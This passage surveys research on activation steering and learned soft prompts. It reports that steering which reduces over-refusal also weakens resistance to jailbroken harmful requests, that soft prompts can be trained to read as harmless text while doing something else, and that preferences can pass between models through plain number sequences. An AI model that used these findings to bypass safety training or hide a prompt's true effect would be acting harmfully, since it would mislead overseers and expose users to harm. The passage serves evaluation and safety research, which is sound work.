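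The researchers tested only one simple kind of steering vector and chose its layers by rule of thumb. They scored the summaries automatically, so they may have missed subtler factual errors.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker safeguards

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested whether steering can reduce this over-refusal without making the models less safe. It compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

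One method, partial orthogonalization, is designed for this problem. It finds one direction in the hidden states for needless refusals and another for justified ones, and subtracts from the first whatever it shares with the second. It then removes what is left of the first direction from the model's hidden states. The table shows the method's effect in percent. "Disguised" requests are harmful requests that come after a jailbreak, a text written to get around safety training.

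| Model | Harmless requests answered, familiar set | Harmless requests answered, new set | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

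The intended change carried over to the new set of harmless requests, and the models remained about as safe on plain harmful ones. But safety on disguised requests fell on all four models, and with every other method too, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. A developer who tested only the first two kinds of request would miss this drop. The methods that reduced over-refusal the most were often the ones that weakened safety the most.

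Goyal and Daumé offer a plausible explanation. When they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore does the same for disguised ones. Including disguised requests in the training data might help, but Goyal and Daumé doubt it would protect against new kinds of disguise.

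### What these studies imply for learned prompts

Both studies tested activation steering, so their numbers don't apply to prefixes or suffixes. But Zhu and Zhu's theorem shows that the mechanisms overlap, and a prefix that takes too much attention away from the source text could also lead to invented facts in a summary. SynTra's postfix reduced invented facts, so the training objective probably matters as much as the method.

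The over-refusal result is a concern for anyone who trains a prompt to make a model more compliant. If disguised harmful requests and harmless ones look alike to the model, a prompt trained on harmless requests could weaken safety in the same way. The result gives no reason to expect this from a prompt that makes a model less toxic or more cautious. The more obvious risk there is needless refusals.

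One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods is trained much like the simplest soft prompts, by learning a vector that makes good answers more likely. On Qwen2.5 7B, this vector lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 62 to 33 percent. The other methods had little effect on general skills. A learned prompt could do similar damage, so its developer should run a test like MMLU even when the steered answers look fine.

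### Why soft prompts don't read as instructions

It is hard to judge a steered model by reading its trained vectors. Lester and colleagues found that the real words closest to these vectors make little sense as a sequence. Training does not push the vectors toward real words or the sequence toward grammar.

A readable result can be worse, because it may have nothing to do with the prompt's effect. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, demonstrated this by training soft prompts to do one task while reading as an unrelated text. Their loss adds a penalty for moving away from the chosen text:

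$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here *P* is the soft prompt, *E* contains the input embeddings of the chosen text, *L* is the text's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The experiments used 62 texts on five classification tasks with GPT-2 large. For film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 percent, and the words closest to the trained vectors overlapped 98 percent with the chosen text. Results were similar on the other tasks, although the overlap was only 86 percent on one of them. Texts of four tokens worked less well. One soft prompt that read as a line of program code sorted reviews into five grades as accurately as an unrestricted prompt.

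This is possible because many different vectors have the same closest word. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the closest word to a vector is the one whose embedding has the larger dot product with it. The first word is then closest to both (0.6, 0.5) and (3, −2), but these are quite different inputs, and the model's many layers can turn the difference into different behaviour. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2 percent on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent on the largest, which has more layers.

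Khashabi and colleagues also made prompts that read as a correct description of their task, but these did no better than prompts that read as unrelated text. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary soft prompt has a misleading reading, since the researchers created these readings deliberately. But someone selling a prompt that ranks job applicants could likewise give it a harmless reading that hides discrimination against a minority.

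### Asking the model to explain its prompt

A model might be able to describe a soft prompt that its users can't read, but asking it directly often fails. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* found that its image model treated a trained vector as the nearest real token, usually the space token that training had started from.

*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) describes an attempt to train vectors that the model can put into words. During training, the vector takes the place of § in the short sentence "Please §." A vector trained this way to produce Spanish activated the internal features that the researchers associated with Spanish, while one trained without the sentence activated few or none of them. When the researchers used the first vector and asked the model what it had been told, its answer was "Please respond in Spanish." The method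 also worked for vectors trained to produce short answers or deliberately wrong ones.

The model's descriptions of a soft prompt were less definite when the behaviour had no simple name. The researchers trained a soft prompt to imitate a steering vector that makes the model theatrical and literary. The model then described the prompt in many ways, such as writing in the style of William S. Burroughs or J.G. Ballard, and also named characters that don't exist. No single description covered the whole behaviour. The project summary shows that such descriptions are possible, but it reports no success rates, so it doesn't establish that they are dependable.

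One way to check a description is to use it as a written prompt in place of the trained vectors, but this test needs a control. In the image study, the model described the pictures with the soft prompt in place, and the researchers condensed these descriptions into a written prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 on finding objects, but one produced the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so almost all of the benefit came from describing the pictures, not from the trained vectors.

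Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text. When used as prompts on new tasks, its translations scored 0.22 for word overlap with the correct answers, while the soft prompts scored about 0.70. Correct task descriptions also scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so bad translation doesn't explain the whole gap.

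Some translations were badly wrong. For a prompt that graded the sentiment of film reviews, the translator wrote instructions for sorting invitations and requests to retweet. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that their translator learned only to name the task, not to explain how the prompt solves it, and that each base model probably needs its own translator.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports the strongest results. The researchers told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue number sequences. Fine-tuning another model on these sequences can pass on the preference, although they contain no mention of the animal. Instead of fine-tuning, the researchers trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the sequences and asked the model to repeat its "system prompt". The model often gave only a generic answer, so they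 built a description of the soft prompt sentence by sentence, each time keeping the versions that best predicted the training data.

The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 7 for the best rival method. Choosing the best of many complete descriptions also succeeded in 18. But the hidden behaviour in these cases came from a short written instruction, so a good description had to exist. The method was less reliable when activation steering had produced the preference instead.

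### Counting vectors to measure depth

Unlike LM-Steer, learned prompts can change more than wording. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a way to measure how accessible a behaviour is: count the trained vectors needed to bring it out. For a model *M*, task data *D* and a target loss *T*, the "conditional distance" is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : \mathcal{L}(M, D, n) \le T \,\}$$

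where $\mathcal{L}(M, D, n)$ is the loss with *n* trained vectors. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model already does. If the task has no natural target, the researcher can look for the point at which more vectors stop helping.

The table shows the loss for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. In the pathfinding task, the model had to list the moves between two points on an 8 × 8 grid.

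| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 23.5 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| Pathfinding | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Very few vectors are needed to make the model repeat one token, but results on chess were still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors. Even then, the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors were combining parts of unrelated mechanisms in the model to improve surface features, such as the format of the moves. The loss can therefore fall because the model is imitating a skill better, even if it has not acquired that skill.

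Nordby also tested how deep ordinary fine-tuning goes, using the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. The chat version predicted general web text slightly worse than the original, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310. With 64 trained vectors on each model, the losses were 2.294 and 2.285, so the gap shrank by almost two thirds. With its vectors, the chat model still tended to write dialogues but was more willing to go along with questionable requests. This suggests that part of its chat training was shallow. A developer could test a safety prefix similarly, by counting how many opposing vectors it takes to undo it.

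The number of vectors is only a rough measure. Training was sometimes unstable, and Nordby lacked the computing power to finish most runs, which may be why 64 vectors did worse than 16 in pathfinding. Vectors also contain more numbers in larger models, so one vector doesn't carry a fixed amount of information. If no soft prompt brings out a behaviour, the model may lack it, or the training may have failed to find it. All the models were small, and chess and pathfinding are very different from the dangerous abilities that the method is meant to detect.

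Nordby recommends the method to AI companies and authorised evaluators, since it requires a model's weights. Anyone else who has the weights can use the same training to produce unwanted behaviour.

### Undoing steering and combining it with other safeguards

Supporters of steering can reply that it takes little compute, is reversible and works alongside safeguards trained into the weights. The compute argument is strong. *DIAL* (2026), for example, introduces a small trained network that adjusts how strictly a frozen model follows an instruction. Gemma-2-9B kept 96 to 99 percent of its normal output speed when steered this way. Combining this steering with a written prompt also made models better at following instructions that software can check, such as answering in a given format.

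Another advantage is that removing the trained numbers restores the frozen model exactly. However, removing them doesn't undo their effects on a conversation already in progress. The steered answers remain in the context, and after prefix tuning or activation steering, the cache still contains keys and values computed while the steering was active. To reset the conversation fully, the software must delete those answers and process the remaining text again.

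Steering a safety-trained model can strengthen or weaken its existing safeguards. Xenos and colleagues cite some work in which steering made models more resistant to jailbreaks and other work in which it bypassed their refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models that already had safety training, and found that steering made that training easier to get around. A developer who adds a learned prompt to a safety-trained model therefore has to test the two together on harmless requests and on harmful ones, both plain and disguised.
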